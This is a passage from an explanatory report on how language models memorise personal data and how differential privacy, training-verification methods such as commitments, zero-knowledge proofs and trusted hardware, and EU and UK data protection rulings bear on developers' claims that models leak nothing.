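4. It adds up the clipped gradients, then adds random noise from a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ × C to every entry.
5. In most versions, it divides the result by the batch size before adjusting the weights.

After the last step, an accounting program combines the privacy losses of all the steps into one ε and δ.

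Clipping limits how much one record can change the weights in a step, and the noise hides changes of about that size. Random sampling adds protection because an attacker can't tell which batches, if any, contained the record. The model can still learn patterns that thousands of records share, because their gradients add up while the noise stays the same size. For this reason, Sinha and colleagues at Google recommend training a much smaller model with much larger batches than a developer would otherwise use.

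### A limit on extraction

Che and colleagues worked out what the definition implies for an attacker who wants to extract a secret. Let κ be the attacker's best chance of guessing the secret without the record, using everything else they know and all the guesses they have. An attack on a model trained without the record succeeds with a probability of at most κ. Training on the record can multiply this probability by at most e^ε. It can also reduce the probability of failure, which was at least 1 − κ, by at most the same factor. If δ is 0, the attacker's probability of success is therefore no greater than the smaller of:

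e^ε × κ and 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − κ)

The table applies this to four secrets.

| Secret | Guessing alone (κ) | Limit at ε = 1 | Limit at ε = 2 | Limit at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random nine-digit number, one guess | 1 in a billion | 2.7 in a billion | 7.4 in a billion | 3 in a million |
| The same number, 1,000 guesses | 1 in a million | 2.7 in a million | 7.4 in a million | 0.3% |
| Two unknown digits, one guess | 1% | 2.7% | 7.4% | 99.97% |
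| Yes-or-no attribute with even odds | 50% | 82% | 93% | 99.98% |

With an ε of 2, Marta's phone number stays practically unguessable if it appears in only one record. But if the record states whether she has a certain illness, and the odds were even beforehand, the guarantee allows an attacker to guess correctly up to 93% of the time. For guessing whether a record was in the training data, the limit at the same ε is 88%. The limit for the illness is higher because changing it from yes to no means removing one record and adding another, which counts as two changes.

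These figures are upper limits, and canary audits of real models usually find much less leakage than the stated ε allows. Che and colleagues constructed an artificial procedure that reaches the limit, so no tighter formula holds for every procedure.

The limit applies to an attacker's average success over all the values the secret could have had, so an attacker who always guesses 123456789 will still succeed every time against the one person who has that number. κ also includes whatever the attacker could learn from the rest of the training data. If thirty-nine other pages list Marta's number, κ may be close to 1, in which case limiting what the fortieth page adds would not protect her.

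The formula also shows which extraction tests could disprove a developer's claim. With an ε of 2, a test could recover a yes-or-no attribute 90% of the time, but it would be extremely unlikely to recover a random nine-digit canary on the first guess.

### VaultGemma

Google released VaultGemma in September 2025 as the largest open model trained from the start with differential privacy. It has 1 billion parameters, and its privacy guarantee (ε ≤ 2.0, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰) applies to individual sequences of 1,024 tokens. Sinha and colleagues trained it on the same 13-trillion-token mixture as the largest Gemma 2 model, for 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences per batch.

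That mixture yields about 12.7 billion sequences, so each sequence entered about four batches on average. Multiplying δ by the number of sequences gives roughly 1.4, so by the formula alone, one or two sequences could leak in full. DP-SGD doesn't fail in this all-or-nothing way, though, and the same training run would also satisfy a smaller δ with a somewhat larger ε. Google could have reported such a pair as well.

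The team repeated the Gemma 3 memorisation test on about a million training passages and detected neither exact nor approximate copies. The same kind of test had found memorisation in every ordinary Gemma model, a useful comparison that most clean results lack. If the passages were a random sample, finding no copies in a million means that this test could detect memorisation in fewer than about 3 in a million training passages. The test still has the weaknesses described earlier, such as short prompts, but here the proof covers attacks that the test left out.

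The privacy came at a considerable cost in capability. The table shows scores in per cent on four standard tests.

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Social situations (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

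Google compares the result to ordinary models from about five years earlier. Privacy explains only part of the gap to Gemma 3, because the two models also differ in their training data and methods. But the largest loss was in trivia, as expected from a method that suppresses details found in only a few records.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that privately trained models often fill such gaps with false statements. They fine-tuned GPT-J to write encyclopedia articles and measured how many of its claims the real articles supported. For articles about AI, the real articles supported 37.7% of claims after fine-tuning without privacy and 31.6% after fine-tuning with an ε of 8, compared with 32.9% before any fine-tuning. VaultGemma also made more factual errors than the ordinary Gemma models. The noise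 spreads probability over more candidate tokens, including wrong ones. Someone who asks such a model for a pharmacy's phone number may therefore get an invented number, which could belong to Fernando.

No larger model of this kind seems to have appeared by late 2026, and Ramesh and colleagues were still using VaultGemma in September. Google has shifted its attention to fine-tuning, according to *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, McKenna and colleagues, 2026), a conference talk on protecting customers' own data. A guarantee for fine-tuning covers only the fine-tuning data, so private fine-tuning wouldn't remove Marta's number if the original model had already memorised it.

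VaultGemma's guarantee doesn't cover other models trained on the same data. Google has also published the weights of the Gemma 2 models, which it trained on that data without differential privacy, so anyone looking for a number in the data can attack those models instead.

### A sequence is not a person

Google's software splits long documents over several sequences and packs short ones together. It could also sample the same document up to seven times, but it sampled documents from most sources fewer than three times. The guarantee treats each repeated sequence as a separate unit.

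Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, give the general rule for such groups. If a procedure has a limit of ε for one record, it has a limit of kε for k records together, and δ grows too. Suppose that the orchestra's page fits into one sequence and that all of its copies contain Marta's number. With VaultGemma's ε of 2, the limit on extracting the number with one guess rises as follows:

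| Sequences with the number | Combined ε | Limit on success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7 in a billion |
| 7 | 14 | 0.12% |
| 10 | 20 | 49% |
| 11 | 22 | over 90% |

The real risk may be much lower, since the rule covers the worst case for any private procedure. But it gives Marta practically no assurance about a number that appears on forty pages.

In Google's announcement of VaultGemma, Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the model's answers should hardly depend on a fact found in a single sequence, but that it can generally supply a fact found in many. They treat this as the intended behaviour, which is reasonable for a fact like the capital of France but less so for a home address that hostile strangers have posted across many forums.

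One person's data can also span many sequences, even when none of it is duplicated. In the Enron emails that Chua and colleagues prepared for training, the median sender had two records and the most prolific had 5,049. With an ε of 1 per record, the combined limit for the most prolific sender would be 5,049, which is no protection. Privacy guarantees for chatbots that look up documents while answering have the same gap. *From One Query to Many* (2026), a survey of these guarantees, found that all the ones it compared protected single documents. One common test treats each conversation between a patient and a doctor as a document, with no stated number of conversations per patient.

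### Protecting a whole person

Defenders of differential privacy reply that the developer can choose a larger unit. If the two training sets in the definition differ by everything one person contributed, the guarantee covers all of that person's data. The developer first caps the number of records per person, then either adds enough noise to hide that many records or samples people instead of records and clips each person's average gradient.

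Both the cap and the noise reduce quality. Chua and colleagues measured this on a small GPT-2 model using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. With up to ten emails per Enron sender and no noise, perplexity was 19.5. Lowering the cap to two emails raised it to 23.0, purely because there was less data. With the cap at ten and enough noise for an ε of 8 per sender, it was 28.5, and with an ε of 1 it was 35.2. On book summaries, with each book as a unit, noise raised perplexity much less, from 25.6 to 27.0 at an ε of 8.

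Ganesh and Charles (2025), in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, reduced the harm that noise does to model performance by proving that earlier methods added far more noise than necessary. Their privately fine-tuned models did better than the same model without fine-tuning. But the largest had 350 million parameters, and Ganesh and Charles point out that this harm grows with model size.

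A per-person unit also requires a list of which records belong to whom. Nobody has such a list for the web, though a company has one for its customers' emails. A developer could instead protect whole web documents by removing duplicates and counting all the pieces of a document as one unit. This wouldn't help when forty different documents list the same number.

Even with a perfect list of contributors, a developer who protects each contributor's data can fail to protect someone they mention. If forty customers mention Marta's number in their emails, protecting each customer's data doesn't protect the number. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, notes that per-user protection can still let secrets out, and cites an argument that the ideal unit of protection would be the secret itself. Protecting data that way would require the developer to find every mention of every secret,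 at which point they could simply delete them.

### Errors in the code

The proof applies to the training procedure as written, but the software may do something different. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) cites an analysis that found most published versions of one well-known privacy technique were not differentially private at all.

Cebere and colleagues built a tool that runs a program on two datasets differing by one record, with the same random choices, and compares what happens inside. Any unexpected difference points to a leak. They audited 12 open-source libraries and found 13 violations, but there may be more because they stopped at the first error in each component. One program could set its noise to zero under certain settings. The tool detected no problem in JAX Privacy, the library that supplied VaultGemma's clipping and noise. That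 is reassuring about those parts, but the audit didn't cover the software Google wrote for sampling the data and feeding it in.

Wang and colleagues argue that the standard analysis is mistaken because it covers the noisy sum but leaves out the division by the batch size. One extra record changes that size, and with it the scale of the noise in every weight, so an attacker who can see enough weights might notice the change. In audits on small image datasets, four published methods leaked more than the standard analysis allows. They didn't test VaultGemma. The problem is probably less serious there because VaultGemma's accounting compares a record with a blank in the same place, which keeps the amount of data constant.

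Canary audits can catch large errors of this kind, but an outsider who has only the finished weights can't tell whether the developer added the noise. Confirming that requires separate proof that the training ran as stated.

### The claims it supports

If the mathematics and the software are correct, Google can claim that no single 1,024-token sequence raised the probability of any behaviour of VaultGemma by more than a factor of about 7.4, apart from δ. A developer making such a claim has to name ε, δ, the protected unit and the stage of training the guarantee covers. The developer should also state how many units one person's data may fill, because nobody can work out how well the guarantee protects a person without that number.

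Vendors sometimes promise much more, for example that nobody could ever re-identify a person in their data. NIST, the American standards agency, has published guidelines to help buyers judge such promises.

Differential privacy doesn't support a claim that a model contains no personal data. A privately trained model can still learn a politician's date of birth, which is personal data, from thousands of pages. It may also infer something about Marta from records about other violin repairers, but this isn't a leak under the definition of differential privacy because it would happen without her record. The guarantee also doesn't show that the developer left any particular page out of training.

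Differential privacy offers some support when someone asks a developer to delete their data. If a search of the training data finds Marta's details in only one protected unit, the existing model already behaves much like one trained without them, within the limit ε sets.

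## Why should an outsider believe a test the developer ran?

Suppose a developer publishes the audit of 1,000 people's phone numbers from the earlier example, fills in every item in the table, and reports that it extracted none. An outsider still has to take four things on trust:

- The developer tested the model that it sells.
- The list of people came from the whole training set.
- The attack was strong enough to find memorised numbers.
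- The developer didn't run other tests and leave out the bad results.

Any of these can fail by accident, for example if a team loses track of which version it tested or overlooks a folder of training data. Partial remedies exist for each, and some now work on models with billions of parameters.

### Is the tested model the one on sale?

A hash is a short string that identifies a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. A developer can therefore publish the hash of its weights before a test, which cryptographers call a commitment. This doesn't reveal the weights, but the developer can't switch to another version later without someone noticing.

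The developer can then use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it did a stated calculation correctly while keeping some of the inputs secret. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, describe an audit built this way:

1. The auditor and the developer agree on a measure, such as the model's loss on a text.
2. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights.
3. Only then does the auditor choose the test texts and send them to the developer.
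4. The developer computes the loss, along with a proof that the committed weights produce it.
5. The auditor checks the proof, which takes less than half a second.

The weights are already fixed, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit the test. Producing the proof for a 512-token text takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Liang and colleagues calculated these times by adding up benchmarks of the separate operations, so a complete audit could take longer.

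This method works well for phone numbers. The developer can compute the loss on only the digits, given the text before them. That loss equals −ln q, where q is the probability that one sample produces the number, so a loss of 6.9 means q is about 0.001. For 1,000 numbers and a 13-billion-parameter model, the proofs would take about 36 hours on one graphics processor (GPU), and the auditor wouldn't need to draw any samples. But anyone who checks a proof needs the test text, so the developer can't publish a checkable proof about a private number without publishing the number.

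The proof also doesn't show that customers are using the committed weights. Trusted hardware can help. It is a processor with a sealed area that even the machine's owner can't read or alter, and it can sign a statement, called an attestation, of which software it loaded. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), the developer loads its encrypted model into the sealed area, and the auditor loads the encrypted test code and data. The hardware runs the test and publishes one result, signed together with hashes of the model, code and data. When the developer later offers the model to customers, the hardware checks the model's hash against the published one and won't start if they differ. Each customer can then verify that an answer came from the audited model.

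Schnabl and colleagues tried this on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They used ordinary processors, so the model produced only 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a GPU, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. They also had to compress the model to make it fit. The hardware can certify that the compressed version came from the original, but compression may make a model reproduce less of its training data. A test that finds no personal data in the compressed version is therefore weaker evidence about the model on sale.

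Newer hardware has removed most of this slowdown. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026), of the company Confidential.ai, found that with suitable settings, Nvidia's B200 GPUs ran a model about 1–3% slower with the protection on. They measured only speed and assumed the protection was secure. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, such hardware usually offers limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, and it isn't yet practical for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Users also have to trust the manufacturer, which controls the signing keys.

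### Was that the whole dataset?

A developer can commit to a dataset by hashing every record, hashing the results in pairs, and repeating this until one hash remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root. To show later that a record was in the dataset, the developer reveals the record and one hash from each level of the tree. For VaultGemma's 12.7 billion sequences, that would be 34 hashes. If a record is as short as a nine-digit number, a computer can hash all billion possibilities within minutes and find the one that matches, so the developer should add a secret random string to each record before hashing it.

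The commitment fixes what the developer declared, but it doesn't show that the developer trained on nothing else. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that this is very difficult to check from outside, because a tester has to know which undeclared records to look for. The alternative is to verify the training itself.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) defined this problem in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* and called a solution a proof of training data. Their procedure works like this:

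1. The developer hashes all the records and combines the hashes into one number, which determines the model's random starting weights and the order of the records. Changing one character in one record would change the whole order.
2. During training, the developer regularly saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints.
3. Afterwards, the developer gives the auditor the data, the code and the checkpoints.
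4. The auditor checks whether each checkpoint has an unusually low loss on the records just before it. Models briefly overfit to what they have just seen, so the declared records should leave a trace that fades later.
5. The auditor repeats a few stretches of training and checks that each ends close to the next checkpoint.

The loss checks use 1.3% as much compute as the original training if the auditor samples 1% of the records. Repeating stretches of training requires additional compute and similar hardware. But only the repeated training can reveal undeclared records, because the auditor doesn't know which records to test with the loss checks. In the experiments on a small GPT-2 model, the smallest addition was 5% of one stretch, or about 25 million tokens. A hospital's 20,000 letters, at 500 tokens each, would total 10 million. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't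 yet deal with small additions.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) describe a program that runs alongside the training software and signs a record of every step. The record includes a hash of the data and compact fingerprints of the weights before and after the step. The program also repeats a random 1% of the steps to check that the declared data produces the recorded weights. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the program made training at most 19% slower. If undeclared data affected 300 steps, the repeats would have a 95% chance of catching at least one, but if it affected only one step, the chance would be 1%. The program runs on the developer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't alter or imitate it.

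Zero-knowledge proofs of training would remove that assumption. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer commits to the data and the weights, proves that training on that data produced those weights, and later answers auditors' questions about them. This is almost exactly what an outsider needs, but Liang and colleagues report that it took 328 seconds per training step for an image model with only 3.5 million parameters.

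Fine-tuning is more practical to prove because LoRA changes few weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds of proving per step, so 10,000 steps would take two to four days. Anyone could then check the final proof on a laptop in a fifth of a second. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects performance figures for other systems, and the table includes some of them.

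| What the auditor gets | Largest model | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Loss checks on saved checkpoints (Choi and colleagues) | 1 billion parameters | 1.3% of training compute, plus repeated stretches |
| A signed record of every step (Liu and Sharma) | 2 billion | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
| A zero-knowledge proof of ordinary training (Kaizen) | 10 million, an image model | About 15 minutes per step |
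| A zero-knowledge proof of LoRA fine-tuning (VeriLoRA) | 13 billion | Up to 4 minutes per step, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself |
| A zero-knowledge proof that training clipped the gradients and added the declared noise (VeriDP) | 11 million | Up to 8.5 seconds per record |
| An attestation from trusted hardware (Asad and Grunseid) | 43 billion | 10–13% more time, on one machine with eight GPUs |

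A proof like VeriDP's could settle whether Google added the noise it claims for VaultGemma, but VaultGemma has about 90 times as many parameters as the largest model VeriDP has handled.

None of these methods has yet been applied to the largest commercial models. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites an estimate that existing proofs would multiply the cost of training such models by about 500,000. It proposes proving only randomly chosen training steps. The developer would commit to the data, the starting weights and the model's design beforehand, and devices on the network cables would independently record hashes of the traffic between machines. The paper estimates that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters, and that a working prototype would take about 36 months, until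 mid-2029. The system doesn't exist yet, and its first version wouldn't cover reinforcement learning or models that use only part of their weights for each token.

### Was the attack strong enough?

The developer's choice of attack can greatly change the result. When Melis and colleagues tested an image classifier with Meta's toolkit, the full version of LiRA implied an ε of at least 2.37, while a version that needs less compute implied only 1.11 for the same data. A developer could truthfully publish either number. The toolkit is public, so an outsider with the necessary access could run the stronger attack too.

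An outsider can also supply the test records. For canaries, this could work as follows:

1. The auditor writes 2,000 invented records and tosses a coin for each.
2. The auditor publishes a commitment to the full list and the coin tosses.
3. The developer receives only the records that won the toss, about 1,000, and adds them to the training data.
4. After training, the developer commits to the weights.
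5. The auditor scores all 2,000 records and then reveals the list, so that anyone can check it against the commitment.

The developer hasn't seen the withheld records when it fixes the weights, so it can't have trained on them. The auditor can then calculate error rates in the usual way for canaries. The same design works with real records if they belong to someone independent, such as a publisher with unreleased articles.

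A few of the canaries should appear hundreds of times in the training data, so that an outsider can tell a safe model from a broken test. The model will almost certainly memorise these, so if the attack misses them, either the attack is too weak or the developer didn't add them properly. In both cases, a clean result for the other records is little evidence that the model didn't memorise them.

Auditors who choose their own attacks find out more, but they need access to token probabilities and to the version of the model from before chat training, without its output filter. If they inspect the training data, they also need tools to search it efficiently.

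### Did the developer report every result?

Suppose a test would expose a leaking model 90% of the time. As calculated earlier, a pass should raise an outsider's confidence in the developer's claim from 50% to about 91%. Now suppose the developer runs ten independent versions of the test and publishes only the best result. A leaking model would pass at least one of them 65% of the time, so the published pass should raise the outsider's confidence only to about 61%, even if every detail in the report is accurate.

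Medical researchers deal with a similar problem by registering trials in advance. A developer could publish a commitment to its test plan, including the attack code, the number of runs and the rule for deciding what counts as a leak. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the hardware itself sends the signed result to a public log. Registration doesn't reveal tests that the developer ran privately beforehand. These matter less if the auditor draws a new random sample after the developer has committed to the weights, because a lucky result on an earlier sample wouldn't help the developer pass.

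### "This hospital's records were not used"

Suppose a hospital suspects that its patients' letters have leaked, and a developer wants to show that it didn't train a new model on any of them. With the tools above, the process could look like this:

1. The hospital gives an independent auditor its 20,000 letters and publishes a commitment to them. Neither side can later change which letters the claim covers.
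2. Before training, the developer publishes commitments to the starting weights and to the data for every stage, including fine-tuning.
3. The auditor's software searches the data inside the developer's secure facility. It also recomputes the root of the Merkle tree, which confirms that these are the committed files.
4. The developer shows that training used the committed data and nothing else, through a signed record, trusted hardware or a zero-knowledge proof. **This step still needs trust.**
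5. The developer publishes the hash of the finished weights, and the auditor checks that it matches both the end of the training record and the model on sale.
6. The auditor tests the finished model for signs of the letters as a cross-check.

The search is feasible for large datasets. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) searched all 8.3 tebibytes of the OLMo 2 models' main training data for passages that shared at least 40 words in a row with its test documents, but cautions that shorter or heavily reworded copies may remain. Such a search would miss a two-line prescription, so the auditor should also look for patient numbers and for names next to dates of birth. The auditor can measure how often the search misses copies by slightly rewording random passages from the data and checking whether the software still finds the originals.

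How much trust the training step requires depends on the model's size. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the hospital would have to trust the program that signs the training record and accept that random repeats could miss a few undeclared steps. For one with 40 billion, it would have to trust the hardware manufacturer. For the largest commercial models, it would have to take the developer's word. In that case, the search may prove that the letters aren't in the declared data, but not that they played no part in training.

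A training record can also miss data used before the record begins. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) notes that a developer might train on its own data before training on the dataset it declares. If the developer starts from another company's finished model, the hospital needs the same evidence about that model. Even a perfect record wouldn't show whether some of the declared text came from a chatbot trained on the letters.

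For the cross-check, an auditor could use the test in *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2026), which is designed to show that a model wasn't trained on a dataset. Two models that haven't trained on a dataset tend to rank its tokens similarly by likelihood, and the rankings are less similar if one of the models has trained on it. The auditor needs the token probabilities and a second model that certainly wasn't trained on the letters, such as one finished before the hospital wrote them. Shetty and colleagues report that the test reliably cleared unused datasets without wrongly clearing used ones. But it assesses a dataset as a whole, so it might miss training on a few patients' letters.

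A dishonest developer may attack any step of this process, so the process is only as reliable as its weakest step. The developer also has to keep a record while training the model. Without one, it can still allow a search of its files afterwards, but the hospital has to trust that those are the files the developer used.

### What developers object to

Developers have good reasons not to open their systems to everyone. How a company chooses and filters its training data does much to distinguish its model from others, and an auditor may later work for a competitor. The developer can instead let the auditor's software process the data while the auditor sees only hashes and results. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes doing this on a sealed group of computers that both sides trust. The developer checks beforehand that the machines can't contact the outside world or store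 anything permanently. Lawfare reports that the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated how both sides can inspect the code for this kind of check. Zero-knowledge proofs can hide even more, although Liang and colleagues' version still requires the developer to disclose the model's architecture.

The security objection is strongest for the weights, because anyone who copies them has the whole model and the developer can't take it back. Auditors should therefore bring their tests to the developer's machines instead of taking the weights away. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes checking random samples of committed records on computers with no network connection. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that outsiders can choose which to trust. This makes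 the result more credible, but a flaw in any one of the machines could expose the model.

One objection to the audit is that it can harm the privacy it is meant to protect. Auditors who read training data see the personal details of people who never agreed to it, and the hospital has to give its patients' letters to another organisation. Even a yes-or-no answer about one named person can reveal that they were a patient. The auditor can reduce these risks by reporting only totals, deleting the letters afterwards and working under a legal duty of confidentiality.

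But an auditor who sees only totals may miss what nobody thought to search for. If the developer's files contain the letters in translation, the search will find no matches, while a person reading a random sample might recognise them. Letting people read a small sample is therefore worth the loss of privacy, provided they can't take copies.

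## What evidence do regulators ask for, and is it enough?

European data protection law covers personal data but not anonymous information, which doesn't relate to anyone identifiable. A developer who shows that a model is anonymous takes its weights outside the law. Marta Keller, the violin repairer, would then have no right to learn what the weights hold about her or demand that it be deleted. If the model isn't anonymous, the company that runs it needs a legal basis for running it and has to deal with requests like hers. Either way, the law covers the training data and any personal data that users type in or the chatbot looks up.

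The European Data Protection Board (EDPB)'s *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) is the main guide to judging developers' claims about what personal data a model memorised. The EDPB is where national supervisory authorities agree common positions on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law.

A claim of anonymity can affect whether a developer may use a model it built unlawfully. Suppose a company collects posts from a patients' forum without a legal basis and trains a model on them. If the model retains personal data, a supervisory authority may decide that the original breach also makes the model's later use unlawful. If the company has since made the model anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR doesn't apply to running it and that the original breach shouldn't affect its use. If a model retains personal data, a firm that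 deploys it but didn't develop it should check where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found a breach.

### The EDPB's two-part test

In September 2024, the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous. The EDPB answered in December that it does not, and that authorities should decide case by case. Personal data from the training set may remain "absorbed" in the weights even though nobody can read it there. Some models can never be anonymous, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice.

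For other models, the EDPB set a test with two parts. For any person whose data the developer used in training, both of these likelihoods must be insignificant:

1. that someone extracts personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model, including by statistical methods;
2. that someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to.

Authorities have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain personal data from the model. According to the EDPB, "anyone else" includes people who were never supposed to have the model, so a developer can't assume that the weights will stay secret.

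The word "insignificant" comes from judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. The best known is Breyer (2016), about whether a website operator could identify visitors from their IP addresses. The court treated the risk of identification as insignificant if identifying someone would be illegal or would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour. The standard is therefore based on effort and doesn't correspond to any particular probability.

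Researchers can at least measure effort. In the attack on ChatGPT described earlier, $200 worth of queries yielded more than 10,000 memorised passages, or about two cents each. Looking for one person can also be cheap. In the earlier example, an attacker needed about 2,300 answers for a 90% chance of seeing Marta's number, which would cost $2.30 at a tenth of a cent per answer. The attacker would still have to ring the numbers to find the right one, but a few dollars and an afternoon of calls do not seem disproportionate for a stalker.

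The required level of testing depends on who can access the model. The EDPB contrasts a model available only to a company's employees with a public one, which an unknown number of people can attack with unknown methods. Gemma 3 is public, since anyone can download its weights.

### The evidence on the list

The EDPB lists the kinds of evidence that authorities may consider. It stresses that other approaches are possible and that having or lacking any single item doesn't decide the matter. The table gives the main items and the most important gap each one leaves.

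| Evidence | What authorities should examine | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of sources | Steps to avoid or limit collecting personal data | How much personal data the chosen sources still contain |
| Data preparation | Anonymisation, pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes) and filters | What the filters missed |
| Training method | Measures against overfitting, and privacy techniques such as differential privacy | How many protected records one person's data fills |
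| Limits on outputs | Measures that make queries less likely to return personal data | What someone with the weights can extract |
| Audits of the design | Code reviews and theoretical analysis | Whether the finished model behaves as the analysis predicts |
| Attack tests | The scope, frequency, quantity and quality of the developer's tests | Every attack that the developer didn't try |

The EDPB acknowledges two of these gaps in its own text. It accepts that limits on outputs may do nothing to prevent direct extraction, and it warns that passing a test against well-known attacks is evidence of resistance to those attacks only. Its footnotes cite the ChatGPT attack and the paper arguing that membership inference can't prove that a model was trained on particular data.

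The EDPB also describes documents that a developer should ideally be able to produce, including risk assessments, the measures taken for each source of training data, and reports on who tested the model, when, how and to what extent. These documents would contain much of what published model reports leave out, such as the number of passages tested. But the EDPB doesn't ask for the test's sensitivity, which an authority needs to work out how much memorised data the test could have missed if it found none.

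The EDPB suggests considering the ratio between the amount of training data and the number of parameters. A model with relatively few parameters can't store most of its training data, so a high ratio rules out wholesale copying. But the ratio is almost irrelevant to whether the model memorised any one person's data. As calculated earlier, a model with room for only a tiny fraction of its training text could still hold hundreds of millions of phone numbers.

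If an authority can't confirm from the documents that the developer took effective measures to anonymise the model, it may find that the developer has breached the GDPR's accountability duty, which requires organisations to be able to demonstrate their compliance. The authority doesn't need to extract any personal data from the model first. This matters because an outsider who tries to extract personal data usually has worse prompts, worse access and less money than the developer, and will often find nothing.

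A model can still be legal if the developer's claim of anonymity fails. The developer then has to comply with the GDPR, for example by showing that it has a legitimate interest in processing the data and that people's rights don't override that interest.

### Do the weights contain personal data at all?

Hamburg's data protection authority took a different view in a discussion paper in July 2024, five months before the EDPB's opinion. It argued that a large language model doesn't store personal data, because training breaks text into tokens and turns them into statistical relationships that no longer refer to an individual as a name or customer number does. It added that a correct output might be a coincidence and that attacks to extract training data could take disproportionate effort. On this view, keeping a model on a server isn't processing personal data, so Marta could object to what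 a chatbot prints but couldn't demand changes to the weights. Hamburg still held that developers must obey the law when they train a model and when its outputs contain personal data.

The argument is right that nobody can open the weights file and find Marta's digits. But the experiments with random codes rule out coincidence as a general explanation, since models reproduced strings that they could have learned only from a training record. The EDPB also points out that information can relate to a person even when it is encoded so that nobody can see the connection without software. For example, an encrypted customer list contains no readable names, but its owner can still look up a customer.

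Hamburg's point about effort is stronger, but it depends on the model. Extraction may be very hard for one model and cost a few dollars for another, so the argument can't show that language models in general contain no personal data. It leads instead to the EDPB's approach of looking at the evidence case by case.

In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) came closer to the EDPB's view. Responding to developers who said that their models don't "store" personal data, ICO (2024) explained that a model may embed training data in a form that allows someone to retrieve it. The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September 2026, though most people still use the old name (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). Its report of 8 October 2026 again considers whether models may themselves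 contain personal data (DIGIT, *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers*, 2026). The lawyer Alex Jameson finds that UK and EU guidance broadly agrees but differs in practical detail, documentation and the treatment of sensitive data (*Mind the gap*).

The disagreement matters for deletion requests. When the ICO consulted on people's rights over generative models, developers mostly argued that retraining a model to erase someone's influence would be impractical. They preferred to handle such requests in the application, mainly through output filters. Civil society groups replied that a developer who can't uphold people's rights is acting unlawfully. If Hamburg is right, a filter that stops the chatbot from printing Marta's number gives her nearly everything she could ask for. If the weights contain personal data, the number stays there despite the filter, and anyone who obtains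 the weights can look for it.

### Personal data for one company but not another

The Court of Justice gave developers a new argument in September 2025, when it ruled in EDPS v SRB. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that handles failing banks, had collected comments from a Spanish bank's shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and sent the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte, which didn't have the key to the codes. The court held that such data isn't necessarily personal data for everyone. For a recipient, it depends on whether the recipient has means it is reasonably likely to use to identify the people. But when the court considered the agency's duty to tell people who would receive their data, it looked at the agency's position, and the agency had the key.

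Applied to models, the ruling suggests that the same weights could be personal data for one company and not for another. A developer has the weights, the token probabilities and the orchestra's full web page, which makes a good prompt. A bakery that rents the chatbot to answer questions about its opening hours has none of these, so it could argue that it has no reasonable means of getting Marta's number from the model.

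The comparison with the ruling is imperfect because Deloitte couldn't identify anyone without a key that the agency kept, whereas anyone may be able to extract a memorised phone number with a few lines of text copied from a web page. The ruling probably changes little for openly published weights, because anyone can run the strongest attacks on them. It helps most where a company has only limited access to the model through a chat window and no reason to attack it.

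In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing a version of this reasoning into the GDPR's definition of personal data, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws. Under the proposal, information wouldn't be personal data for an organisation that can't identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could. The proposal needed approval from the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. In February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, urged them not to adopt this part, arguing that it would narrow the concept of personal data.

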